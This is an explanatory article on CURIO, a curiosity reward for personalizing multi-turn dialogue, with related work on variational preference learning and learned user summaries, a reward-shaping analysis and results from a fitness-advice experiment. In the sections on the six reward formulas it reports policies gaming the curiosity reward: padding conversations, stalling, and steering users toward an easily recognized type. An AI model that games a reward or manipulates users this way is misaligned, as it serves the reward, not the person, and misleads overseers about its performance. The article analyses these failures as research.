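# Yanming Wan's curiosity reward for personalized multi-turn dialogue

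## From one reward for all users to learning about each user

CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective) trains a language model to learn about its user during a conversation. In training, the model receives a small extra reward for each turn that makes the user easier to identify, in addition to the usual reward for doing its task well. Yanming Wan, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Washington, developed CURIO with Jiaxing Wu of Google DeepMind, Marwa Abdulhai of the University of California, Berkeley, Lior Shani of Google Research, and Natasha Jaques, Wan's adviser, who is also affiliated with Google DeepMind. The work came out of Wan's internship at Google DeepMind, which ran from September 2024 to March 2025, according to Wan's CV.

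Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, tested the method on users simulated by other language models. In a fitness-advice task, their best model recommended the right plan in 87.5% of conversations, compared with 68.5% for a model trained the same way without the extra reward. They posted the paper as a preprint on April 4, 2025, and revised it on July 7. The machine-learning conference ICML listed the paper that year, and NeurIPS, another leading conference in the field, then published it in its 2025 main track.

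### One reward for everyone

CURIO is a response to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a language model to what people want. RLHF has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for those choices. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula:

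P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula allows for noise, such as a person occasionally picking the worse answer by mistake, but it doesn't account for two people who both choose carefully and want different things.

Suppose 100 users each compare a long, detailed answer with a short one, and 60 always prefer the long one while 40 always prefer the short one. The best-fitting reward model scores the long answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, because that gap corresponds to a 60% probability that a user prefers the long answer. No individual user has a 60% preference, though. If the second stage simply maximizes the score, any lead is enough to make the language model give everyone long answers, so 40 people always get the answer they don't want. With an even split, the reward model scores both answers equally and gives no basis for choosing between them.

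The same thing happens outside language. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated users who wanted a robot to reach different goals in a maze. A single reward model averaged their preferences, and the robot trained on it settled on a goal that none of them wanted.

### Variational preference learning

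To address this, Poddar and colleagues propose variational preference learning (VPL), which gives the reward model a second input, a description of the user. The system infers this description from a handful of the user's earlier choices.

The user supplies a few comparisons (one to eight in the language experiments), each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a mark on the preferred one. VPL doesn't need personal details such as age or nationality, but training requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

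A frozen language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A small network, the encoder, combines the two lists in each comparison, and an attention layer pools all the comparisons into a mean and a spread for a hidden vector z. In the version built on the language model GPT-2, z has 512 entries. The encoder produces a distribution rather than a single point because a few choices rarely show exactly what someone likes. The system draws a z from that distribution and attaches it to the numbers for a new answer. The reward model scores the two together as r(answer, z), so the same long answer can score high for one user and low for another. The Bradley-Terry-Luce formula is the same, except that r(A, z) and r(B, z) replace r(A) and r(B).

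Encoder and reward model train together to maximize

E[log P(user's choice | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution over z. The first term grows as the reward model, given z, gets better at predicting what the user chose on a further pair. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far q lies from p(z), a default distribution over users. The first term minus the second is a lower bound on the log-probability of the user's choices. That log-probability is intractable because it requires an integral over every possible z. The encoder receives no group labels. If the data includes both users who prefer detail and users who prefer brevity, putting them in different regions of z improves predictions, so training favors this separation.

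The penalty had little effect in the language experiments. Poddar and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.0001 on one dataset and zero on the other, so on the second the method amounts to predicting choices from a compressed description of the user.

The users in both datasets are constructed. In *Pets*, two groups rank four animals. Both groups like birds best and rabbits least, but they disagree about cats and dogs. The other dataset comes from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which each answer has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Each "user" represents one of those scores, so one always prefers the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues dropped the pairs of answers on which all the users agreed, and measured how often each reward model predicted the preferred answer.

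| Test set | Base model | Single reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pets*, cats against dogs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| *Pets*, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

In the second row, the average can easily hide the problem because the groups agree on five of the six possible pairings. A model that gets those five right and guesses at random between cats and dogs scores about 92%. VPL also worked when users answered carelessly. It still beat the single reward model when a quarter of the user's choices were flipped at random, and matched it when half were flipped, which left no information in the choices.

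VPL did much less well in a later test. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, ran it on two-user UltraFeedback data with newer base models. With the smallest of these, VPL reached 58.4%, against 58.1% for a single reward model. It did slightly worse than the single reward model with a larger model from the same family, and two points better with a Llama model. Nam and colleagues suspect that compressing everything about a user into a fixed-length vector loses too much information.

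The choice of comparisons probably matters too. In the original experiments, every user's comparisons came from the same small pool, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama. An encoder could learn what each answer in that pool implies without learning to interpret unfamiliar comparisons. One later experiment fits this explanation. When Nam and colleagues trained VPL on users who cared about cats and dogs and tested it on users who cared about birds and rabbits, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 45%, no better than guessing.

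### Choosing which questions to ask

VPL also includes a procedure for deciding what to ask a new user, since some comparisons reveal more than others. This procedure is the closest forerunner of the curiosity reward. In *Pets*, both groups prefer the bird to the rabbit, so asking a user to choose between those two reveals nothing about which group the user belongs to. If the user chooses between a cat and a dog instead, a single answer identifies the group, which provides one bit of information if the groups are equally common.

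Poddar and colleagues generalize this with mutual information, the expected drop in uncertainty about z once the answers come in:

I(z; answers) = H(z) − E[H(z | answers)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The procedure samples many candidate batches of questions. For a batch of N questions there are 2^N possible patterns of answers, so between 4 and 256 for the two to eight questions they used. The encoder processes every pattern, the system calculates how much the batch would narrow down z on average, and the batch with the largest gain wins.

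This worked well in simulated robot tasks. According to the paper's main text, it achieved the same performance with half as many questions. According to an appendix, about two chosen questions were as useful as about eight random ones. Poddar and colleagues did not try the method on language models, though they suggest it could work there too.

The procedure runs once, after training, and every new user then gets the same batch of questions, all of them comparisons from an existing dataset. This is efficient, but unlike in a conversation, the user's answer to one question does not affect what is asked next.

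### From a questionnaire to a conversation

Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume in their experiments that a new user will answer survey questions. They hope later work can draw on preferences that come up naturally while the user talks, which is the approach CURIO takes.

CURIO keeps VPL's central idea that the system has to infer something hidden about the user. Here the hidden part is a user type, such as a student's learning style. A separate language model, called the user model, assigns a probability to each type based on the conversation so far. These probabilities, called the belief, change as the user replies. The user doesn't mark preferred answers beforehand.

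The larger change is that Wan and colleagues train the policy model, which holds the conversation. VPL's language experiments produced reward models but did not use them to train a chatbot. In CURIO, part of the policy model's reward depends on the belief about the user. A question that helps tell one type of user from another directly increases that reward, so the model can learn to ask it at a sensible moment. It can also base its next question on the user's last answer, whereas VPL finds informative questions through a separate calculation over a dataset.

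Wan and colleagues present this as a way to personalize without the "extensive user history" that other methods require, which a new user does not have. The claim holds for the finished system. The policy model starts with an empty conversation and no profile, and because the curiosity reward is used only during training, no one has to tell the model the user's type.

The accuracy-based rewards work best, but they require knowing every user's true type during training, because they reward the policy model for raising the probability of that type. Experimenters know the types of simulated users because they assign them. With real people, they would have to choose a list of types in advance and collect labels. CURIO therefore needs more information than VPL, which needs to know only that a set of choices came from one person and works out the groupings itself. Wan and colleagues also tried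 entropy-based rewards, which use no true types and reward certainty alone, but these led the policy model to steer conversations toward one type regardless of who the user was.

### Describing users in words

Nam and five colleagues, including Wan and Jaques, kept VPL's reliance on past data but replaced its vector with a short written summary of what the user likes. In their method, PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), one language model writes this summary from the user's past conversations, and the reward model reads it along with each candidate answer. They posted the paper in July 2025 as *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* and published it under a new title at ICLR 2026.

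The summarizer learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice, so a summary is judged only by how well it helps predict choices. The two models train at the same time. On *Pets*, an untrained summarizer sometimes focused on incidental patterns in the data, such as a supposed taste for short factual sentences, while the trained one wrote that the user was interested in cats.

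On two-user UltraFeedback data, where VPL had barely improved, PLUS reached 69.4% accuracy, matching a reward model that was given the user's true preference in words. With four users, PLUS reached 62.1%, compared with 53.5% for a single reward model and 70.6% for the model given the true preferences. Training the summarizer mattered more than its size. On the two-user data, accuracy was only 59.3% with summaries from GPT-4o, a far larger model that Nam and colleagues did not train. After the switch from cats and dogs to birds and rabbits, PLUS was still 93.7% accurate.

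Real people's choices were harder to predict. Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many countries, where it predicted users' choices 62.9% of the time, against 59.8% for a single reward model and 60.4% for VPL. The gain was small, and all the personalized reward models did poorly on users absent from training. The summaries were more useful as instructions to GPT-4o. For 308 new users, another reward model scored the personalized answers above GPT-4o's default answers 72% of the time. That model was given what the users had said about themselves in a survey; the users did not rate these answers. Users can also read a text summary and could correct it, which they couldn't do with a vector of 512 numbers.

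In her July 2025 ICML workshop talk, *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, Jaques presented VPL, the learned summaries and the curiosity reward as three parts of one program. VPL and the learned summaries make better use of what a user has already said or chosen. Only the curiosity reward, CURIO, trains a model to seek more information from the user.

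Wan's work on this subject began with robots. Wan's stated main aim, on a personal homepage, is to build AI models that "better understand human intentions and take actions in the real world". A 2022 project with Jiayuan Mao and Joshua Tenenbaum, HandMeThat, tested whether machines could interpret ambiguous instructions using the state of a room and the person's earlier actions. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Wan and four co-authors had a system infer the person's goals as an explicit reasoning step before it acted. Both projects start from an instruction, whereas CURIO applies the same aim to conversations where the user may not yet have mentioned what the model most needs to know.

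## How the curiosity reward works

### The user as a hidden variable

Researchers who train chatbots by reinforcement learning usually describe a conversation as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state s is the conversation so far, the action a is the model's next message, and the user's reply leads to the next state. A reward R(s, a) measures how good the message was. This description does not distinguish between users whose conversations so far are identical.

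Wan and colleagues add a user type u, which stays fixed throughout the conversation. The user's replies now depend on u, as does the reward, written R(s, a | u). A student who learns best from stories and one who learns best from hands-on work may answer the same question differently, and the same lesson may suit one and bore the other. The policy model never receives u, which makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for decisions in which a relevant fact is hidden. The usual approach is to keep a belief about the hidden fact and update it as evidence comes in. In CURIO, the user model does this.

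A perfect learner would need no curiosity reward, because it would learn from the task reward alone that asking a question now leads to better advice later. Wan and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training falls short of this. First, the task reward arrives only at the end of the conversation, so it carries little information about which early messages helped. Second, training data tends to contain more of some kinds of user than of others. If the same exercise plan suits 70% of users, a model that recommends it to everyone succeeds 70% of the time without asking anything. Its first clumsy attempts at asking may well do worse, so it learns to give everyone the majority's plan.

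### One training episode

Four language models take part in an episode. The policy model talks to the simulated user, a fixed model that plays a person of a given type. Wan and colleagues capped these conversations at 10 turns in one task and 6 in the other. When the conversation ends, a reward model reads all of it and produces the extrinsic reward. In the fitness task, a simple rule replaces the reward model and checks whether the recommended plan is the right one.

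The user model outputs a new belief after each of the user's replies. Depending on the task, Wan and colleagues either train this model beforehand or prompt an existing one. They built their system from the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's family of open language models.

The reward for turn t is then

r(t) = r_extrinsic(t) + λ · r_curiosity(t)

where the extrinsic part is zero on every turn but the last, and λ is the weight on curiosity. With λ at zero, the method is the multi-turn RLHF baseline. With a very large λ, the policy model could do best by questioning the user and neglecting the task. The right weight depends on the reward it multiplies, since some of the curiosity rewards have a much wider range than others.

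Training passes these rewards back to earlier turns, multiplied by a discount factor γ of 0.95 for each turn of delay. A value model estimates how much reward is still to come at any point in the conversation. The update makes messages more likely if they lead to more reward than estimated and less likely if they lead to less.

If a six-turn conversation ends in success, worth 1, the opening message receives credit of 0.95^5, or about 0.77, whether it was a well-chosen question or small talk. Useful openings will receive more credit on average, but the difference only becomes clear over many conversations. The curiosity reward reduces the number needed because it credits a good question as soon as the user has answered it.

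The idea of rewarding a learner for finding things out predates CURIO. In *VIME* (2016), Houthooft, Chen and colleagues applied it to continuous control tasks, in which an agent has to learn how its surroundings respond to its movements. Their agent built a model of those surroundings and earned an extra reward whenever an observation changed the model substantially. It did significantly better than agents that explored by rules of thumb. In CURIO, the thing to learn about is the user instead of the surroundings. An agent in a single environment gradually runs out of things to learn, but each new conversation brings a new user, so the belief about the user starts from scratch.

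### Six ways to reward learning

Wan and colleagues tried six formulas for the curiosity reward. In the table, u* is the user's true type, b(t) is the belief before turn t, b(t+1) is the belief after the user replies, n is the number of types, H is entropy and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The last column applies each formula to a three-turn conversation with two possible types, in which the belief in the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on the first turn, rises to 0.9 on the second, and stays there on the third. Logarithms are natural, and the constant c in Ent is set in this example so that an evenly split belief gives zero reward.

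| Reward | Formula | Turns 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | γ·b(t+1)(u*) − b(t)(u*) | 0.07, 0.255, −0.045 |
| DiffLogAcc | γ·log b(t+1)(u*) − log b(t)(u*) | 0.208, 0.411, 0.005 |
| DiffEnt | H(b(t)) − γ·H(b(t+1)) | 0.054, 0.364, 0.016 |
| Acc | b(t+1)(u*) − 1/n | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Ent | c − H(b(t+1)) | 0.020, 0.368, 0.368 |
| InfoGain | KL(b(t+1) ‖ b(t)) | 0.020, 0.226, 0 |

The formulas differ most clearly on the third turn, when the user model's belief stays at 0.9. DiffAcc gives 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.045, a small penalty for continuing once the user is known. Acc gives 0.4 for this turn and for each further turn like it. If the conversation stops after three turns, the discounted total under Acc is 0.84. If it runs to ten turns with the belief still at 0.9, the total is 2.91. Acc therefore rewards prolonging the conversation, and Wan and colleagues observed this kind of padding in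 the education experiment. Under DiffAcc, the same seven extra turns reduce the total from 0.27 to 0.04.

DiffLogAcc penalizes mistakes more heavily than DiffAcc. When the belief in the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one turn, the reward is 0.59 under DiffLogAcc and 0.355 under DiffAcc. When it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the rewards are −1.49 and −0.405, and the DiffLogAcc penalty grows without limit as the belief approaches zero. Because the logarithm of a probability is negative, discounting gives a turn that leaves the belief unchanged a small positive reward under DiffLogAcc, instead of the small negative one it gets under DiffAcc. This reward is trivial at a belief of 0.9 but reaches 0.115 per turn at 0.1, which gives the policy model a mild incentive to stall when the conversation has gone badly.

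DiffEnt, Ent and InfoGain don't use the true type, so all three can reward a conversation that leaves the user model confident in the wrong type. Entropy depends only on how lopsided the belief is. With two types, it is 0.325 whether the belief in the true type is 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose the example is reversed, so that the belief in the true type goes from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.1, and stays there. DiffEnt still gives 0.054, 0.364 and 0.016, but DiffAcc now gives −0.12, −0.305 and −0.005. DiffEnt therefore doesn't favor conversations that identify the true type, and if users of one type are easier to "recognize", it rewards the policy model for pushing everyone toward that type. Wan and colleagues later found this controlling behavior.

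InfoGain, the formula closest to *VIME*, can also go wrong through repetition, because it measures how far the belief moved regardless of direction. A swing from 0.9 to 0.1 earns 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and the swing back earns the same again. A policy model that kept the user model changing its answer could earn this reward every turn without learning anything more about the user. Under DiffAcc, the same round trip gives a small net loss.

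These failures require a miscalibrated user model. A user model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the conversations in which it gives a type 90%, the user is of that type 90% of the time. If the model is perfectly calibrated and also updates correctly on each reply, the average of log b(u*) is exactly −H(b), so DiffLogAcc and DiffEnt give the same reward on average. Without discounting, InfoGain matches them too, and all three equal the mutual information that VPL used to choose its survey questions. Large swings in belief would also be rare, since a calibrated belief of 0.9 can drop to 0.1 at most one time in nine. Using the true type in the reward therefore protects against the user model's errors. This protection is useful because reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the reward, and messages that mislead the user model can raise an entropy-based reward just as good questions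 do.

In December 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues published *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, which also scores a model's grasp of the user turn by turn, but uses the score to train the model to infer preferences rather than ask about them. Their model, PersonalAgent, writes down what each turn of a dialogue reveals about the user. A judge model compares that inference with the true preference on four yes-or-no criteria (whether it is complete, free of made-up details, informative and consistent), and the training reward is a weighted sum of the scores over the turns. Like Acc, this rewards accuracy at each turn rather than improvement in accuracy. The model can't raise its reward by padding the conversation, because the dialogues already exist, but for the same reason the reward can't teach it which question would draw out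 a preference. Zhang and colleagues handle that separately, by fine-tuning PersonalAgent on annotated examples to detect when its profile of the user lacks something it needs and to ask. CURIO uses its reward to train the asking itself, which requires a simulated user who can answer.

### The shaping theorem

Adding rewards to a task is risky, because the learner may find a way to collect the additions and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of addition that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and reward each step from s to s′ with

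F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potential one chooses, the best policy stays the best policy. The learner cannot profit by going in circles, because returning to a state means giving back the potential it gained. They also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes something further about the task. (Rescaling the original reward by a positive factor is harmless too.)

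DiffAcc, DiffLogAcc and DiffEnt have this form, with b(u*), log b(u*) and −H(b) as their potentials, but Acc, Ent and InfoGain don't. Wan and colleagues use the theorem to argue that the first three rewards don't change which policy is optimal, and they suggest that shaping only makes a good policy easier to learn. They acknowledge that the other three have no such guarantee.

The 1999 theorem concerns learners that can see the full state. For hidden states, Wan and colleagues draw on *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), in which Eck, Soh and colleagues defined potentials over beliefs, including one that measures certainty, much as DiffEnt does. They tested their approach on RockSample, a puzzle in which an agent earns 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one, and can leave the grid at any time for another 10. An agent that planned only a few steps ahead tended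 to leave at once, much like a chatbot that gives advice before asking anything. The agent did much better with a potential that favored becoming certain about the rocks before leaving.

The paper is weak evidence for CURIO's guarantee, though. It is a two-page abstract about planning, and Eck and colleagues list training by reinforcement learning as future work. They wrote that invariance "can be shown" along the lines of the earlier proofs and left the full results for later publication. Their potentials depend only on the belief, whereas those of DiffAcc and DiffLogAcc also depend on the true type.

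One can check the guarantee directly by adding up the shaping rewards over a conversation of T turns:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(b(t+1)) − Φ(b(t))] = γ^T Φ(b(T)) − Φ(b(0)), with t running from 0 to T − 1

All the potentials between the first and last cancel, so DiffAcc's total in the worked example is 0.95³ × 0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.27. The initial potential does no harm, even when it depends on the true type, because it is fixed before the policy model writes anything. The final potential can do harm because it depends on how the conversation went. In a task that never ends, discounting would shrink that term to zero if the potential were bounded, but conversations end, so the term remains.

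Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states, one worth 100 points and the other worth nothing. If the good state has a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1,000, shaping changes their values to 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops prevents this, and Grześ points out that this includes episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps, as CURIO's are. By Grześ's account, *Potential-based reward shaping for finite horizon online POMDP planning* (Eck and colleagues, 2016) proves invariance only in the limit, as the planning horizon grows toward infinity. Six or ten turns are far from that limit. With γ at 0.95, the final potential still counts for 74% of its value after six turns and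 60% after ten.

Wan and colleagues don't say that they set the final potential to zero. They do set the value model's estimate to zero after the last turn, but this only means that no further reward is coming, and it doesn't change the last shaping reward. The paper's description of the method therefore omits the condition that the guarantee requires.

### What the missing condition changes

If the final potential were zero, the reward for the last turn of the example would be 0 − 0.9 instead of −0.045. This penalty would cancel the reward the policy model had earned by learning about the user. DiffAcc's total would therefore be −0.5 for this and every other three-turn conversation that started from an even split, including one in which the model learned nothing.

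Without that correction, DiffAcc differs only by a constant from a single bonus at the end of the conversation, equal to γ^T times the final belief in the true type. Both rewards therefore have the same optimal policy, but DiffAcc gives feedback earlier, turn by turn, which should help training.

This probably matters little in the fitness task. The extrinsic reward already depends on the user, so the best policy has to identify the user, and a bonus for doing so mostly rewards the same behavior. The multi-turn RLHF baseline falls short there because training hasn't found that policy, and shaping can help find it without changing the goal.

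The education task is different because its reward model scores a lesson without any information about which student it was for. If the theorem held exactly, shaping could not make the best policy any more personalized than this task reward already makes it. Any improvement in personalization must therefore come from the leftover final bonus, which changes the goal, or from stopping training well short of the best policy, which lets early rewards for learning about the student influence the behavior the model acquires. Both may contribute. Training one model using DiffAcc with a final potential of zero and another using only the final bonus would help distinguish their effects.

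Even the final bonus rewards conversations from which the user model can identify the student's type, rather than good teaching as such. But the user model's input includes the teacher's messages as well as the student's, and a teacher who switches to stories for a student who likes them may well make that student's type easier to identify. To that extent, the bonus can also train the policy model to adapt to the student.

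## The fitness experiment: recommending exercise to simulated users

### The task

In the first test of CURIO, the policy model acts as a fitness adviser and starts with no information about the user. It has to recommend one of eight exercise plans within six turns. Wan and colleagues generated 1,000 users, each with a profile of 20 attributes, and used 800 for training and held out 200.

Only five of the 20 attributes affect which plan is correct: injury history, preference for indoor or outdoor exercise, income, personality (introverted or extroverted) and motivation. A tree of if-then rules maps these five to the correct plan, which serves as the user type in this task. The adviser isn't told which attributes matter, so it can easily use its turns on the other 15. If each question covers one attribute, five questions and a recommendation take up all six turns.

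The task reward depends only on the final recommendation, so an adviser that picks the wrong plan gets zero whether it asked four good questions or none.

### Success rates

Before reinforcement learning, the policy model recommended the right plan in 54.0% of conversations. The multi-turn RLHF baseline raised this to 68.5%. The accuracy-based and entropy-based curiosity rewards raised it to between 82.0% and 87.5%, and DiffAcc had the highest rate.

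These rates come from 200 sampled conversations, so DiffAcc succeeded in 175 and the baseline in 137. DiffAcc's 19-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Even the weakest curiosity reward beat the baseline by 13.5 points, more than three standard errors. The ranking among the curiosity rewards is much less certain. The best and worst differ by 11 conversations, about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. These margins also don't account for variation between training runs, and a second run of the same method might learn to ask different questions.

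The absolute scores are probably a little high. Wan and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its validation score, and they describe no users beyond the 800 and the 200. They therefore seem to have used the held-out users both to choose the version and to grade it, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If there were ten equally good versions, each scored on a separate sample of 200 conversations, the highest score would overstate a true rate of 87.5% by about 3.5 points on average, and a true rate of 68.5% by about 5. This can't explain CURIO's lead, since choosing among a similar number of versions would raise the baseline's score at least as much.

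DiffEnt, which rewards certainty without using the correct plan, still reached about 84%. The user model in this task uses the same rules that assign the plans, so it should seldom be confident and wrong as long as it interprets the user's answers correctly. Rewarding certainty is then nearly equivalent to rewarding accuracy.

### One question makes most of the difference

Wan and colleagues also looked at the questions the models asked. The policy model trained with CURIO learned to ask whether the user was introverted or extroverted, but no model learned to ask about motivation.

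Wan and colleagues don't calculate how much these questions can improve recommendations, but the generator they published can be used to do so. An adviser that knows a user's injury history, indoor or outdoor preference and income, and always recommends the most likely plan given those three facts, can succeed at most about 67.7% of the time. If it also knows the user's personality, the ceiling rises to about 89.6%, and motivation accounts for the rest.

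The baseline's 68.5% and DiffAcc's 87.5% are close to these two ceilings, so asking a single question could explain nearly all of the difference. The baseline is slightly above the lower ceiling, but this could be noise, since its margin of error is about 6 points, and some users may also reveal their personality without being asked.

The example of Khloe, a sample user in the paper, shows why the curiosity reward favors this question. The table shows the belief in Khloe's correct plan as the facts emerge, and the DiffAcc reward for each step with a discount factor of 0.95.

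| Fact learned | Belief in the correct plan | DiffAcc reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.144 | |
| Injury history | 0.192 | 0.038 |
| Prefers indoor exercise | 0.32 | 0.112 |
| Extroverted | 0.8 | 0.44 |

The reward for the personality question is almost four times the reward for the question about indoor exercise, and more than eleven times the reward for the one about injuries. If only extroverts can be assigned Khloe's plan, then learning that Khloe is an extrovert divides the plan's probability by the proportion of extroverts among the remaining users. The increase from 0.32 to 0.8 implies that this proportion is 40%. By the same reasoning, the earlier steps imply that 75% of users give the same injury answer as Khloe and 60% also like indoor exercise. The personality question has the largest reward because Khloe's answer to it is the least common of the three.

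The order of the questions also affects the reward for each one, but doesn't change the result. If asked first, the personality question would raise the belief from 0.144 to 0.36 and earn a reward of 0.198, compared with 0.084 for the indoor question and 0.038 for the injury question.

The baseline benefits from asking about personality only if it also uses the answer correctly. If it asks and then recommends the same plan anyway, it has wasted a turn. Even when it uses the answer correctly, the benefit is hard to detect because the reward is all-or-nothing. Suppose the model asks about personality in one conversation out of 100, and doing so raises its chance of success by the full 22 points. It would take about 18 such conversations, or 1,800 in all, for the improvement to stand out from chance by two standard errors. If imperfect use of the answers halved the gain, it would take more than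 7,000. The curiosity reward reinforces asking even before the policy model has learned to use the answer.

It is less clear why no model asked about motivation. An adviser that knew all five facts could be right every time, so both the task reward and the curiosity reward favor asking. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already tries sometimes, and the starting model may almost never have asked about motivation.

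### The user model already has the rules

The user model can give such a large reward for the personality question because it has the rule tree built in. Each curiosity reward therefore contains information about which attributes determine the plan, while the baseline has to learn this from its successes and failures alone. Once trained, both models start a conversation with the same information, but the model trained with the curiosity reward had much more guidance during training.

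This is the main objection to the experiment as evidence for curiosity. A developer who could write down the rule tree wouldn't need reinforcement learning. A five-question form followed by a lookup would fit within six turns and recommend the right plan every time, assuming users filled it in accurately. The comparison still shows that a per-turn reward can teach a language model to ask for facts that someone has already identified as important, which the task reward alone didn't do. It doesn't show that the policy model can find out for itself what matters about people.

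Wan and colleagues reply that in practice one could train such a user model on users' behavior and choices. For example, a fitness app might have records of users' early conversations and of which plans they kept up. A model trained to predict the plans from the conversations could supply the belief without a hand-written rule.

That would answer much of the objection, but only where the records contain the relevant facts. If earlier advisers never asked about personality, few recorded conversations would mention it, and the user model would have little chance to learn that it matters. The curiosity reward for asking about it would then be small, and the policy model would tend to repeat the earlier advisers' questions. To avoid this, some of the recorded conversations would need to include questions that nobody yet knew were useful. A learned user model would also make mistakes that the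 policy model could exploit. The built-in rules largely remove that risk in this experiment.

### New users, but the same rules

Wan and colleagues explain the baseline's weaker result differently. During training, the baseline did much better with familiar users than with new ones. They suggest it had memorized which superficial details went with which plan among the training users, whereas CURIO was "learning how to learn" about the person in the conversation.

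Memorizing is plausible with only 800 training users and 20 attributes each, and it would explain why the baseline did worse with new people. But the ceilings explain its final score more simply. An adviser that asks about injuries, indoor exercise and income, but not personality, would score about 68% whether or not it had memorized anything. Both explanations could be true, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

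The built-in rules also complicate this comparison, because the rule tree ignores superficial details and the curiosity reward therefore gives no credit for them. CURIO may resist memorizing partly because the rules already specify which details matter. Replacing the built-in user model with one learned from examples, while keeping everything else the same, would show how large this effect is.

The held-out users also test fairly mild generalization. They are new, but the same generator produced them and the same tree assigns their plans, so the questions that worked in training still work. Nam and colleagues set a harder test by switching from users who cared about cats and dogs to users who cared about birds and rabbits. The equivalent here would be a new set of rules, such as one where sleep matters and income doesn't. A policy model might cope with that if it had learned how to find good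 questions, but it would do badly if it had learned only which four to ask.

In their published abstract, Wan and colleagues mention "improved generalization capabilities" in connection with the education task, but the evidence on their project page comes from the exercise task.

### A health coach with real users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, October 2025) comes closer to real fitness advice. Ozolcer and Bae tested a coach that could analyze data from a user's Apple Health app, search the web and send email reminders. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies.

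The ratings offer some support for adapting to the user. Ozolcer and Bae sorted users into four types by health literacy (how well they can find and use health information) and self-efficacy (their confidence that they can handle problems). They used the logs to estimate how other policies would have performed. A policy of always using a tool scored best overall, but the estimates suggested that it would leave people with low literacy and high self-efficacy much less satisfied. There were only seven users across the four types, so the estimate for each type depends on very few people.

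Ozolcer and Bae cite CURIO as one source for their "early information-gain bonus", which they tested only in a simulator, not with real users. The bonus rewards any drop in uncertainty about the user's type during the first two turns, much as DiffEnt does, but it doesn't penalize a rise. The language model stays fixed, and the policy chooses only whether to use a tool, which one, and whether to reply briefly or in detail, so the bonus doesn't teach the system to write better questions.

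With the larger of the two bonuses tested, simulated success rose from 93.5% to 97.0%, and the average time to identify the user's type fell from 6.4 turns to 5.9. These improvements are hard to attribute to better knowledge of the user, because the coach's accuracy in identifying the type was 5.0% without a bonus, 7.5% with the smaller bonus and 4.5% with the larger one. Random guessing among the four types would give 25%. The coach's actions also matched the user's type slightly less often with the larger bonus than without one. Unless the accuracy measure is stricter than its name suggests, the coach was reaching mostly wrong conclusions slightly sooner, and something else caused the gain in success.

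### How often current models ask

CURIO is based on the assumption that language models don't ask enough questions unless they are trained to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a benchmark that covers a much wider range of requests. The benchmark uses real queries to a commercial AI assistant with some of the information removed. For instance, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes a request to "work on" the article. A simulated user reveals a missing detail only when the model asks a question that matches it. Because the researchers know what they removed, they can measure how much of it the model recovers.

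They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which have successors. When the query lacked both a clear goal and important details, the models asked a question between 1.2% and 10.8% of the time. When only the goal was unclear, they asked between 0.8% and 8.8% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better.

Prompting the open model Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions made it ask more often, but did not make it better at telling when to ask. It asked questions on 38.4% of the queries with unclear goals, up from 1.6%, and also on 42.8% of the complete queries, which needed none.

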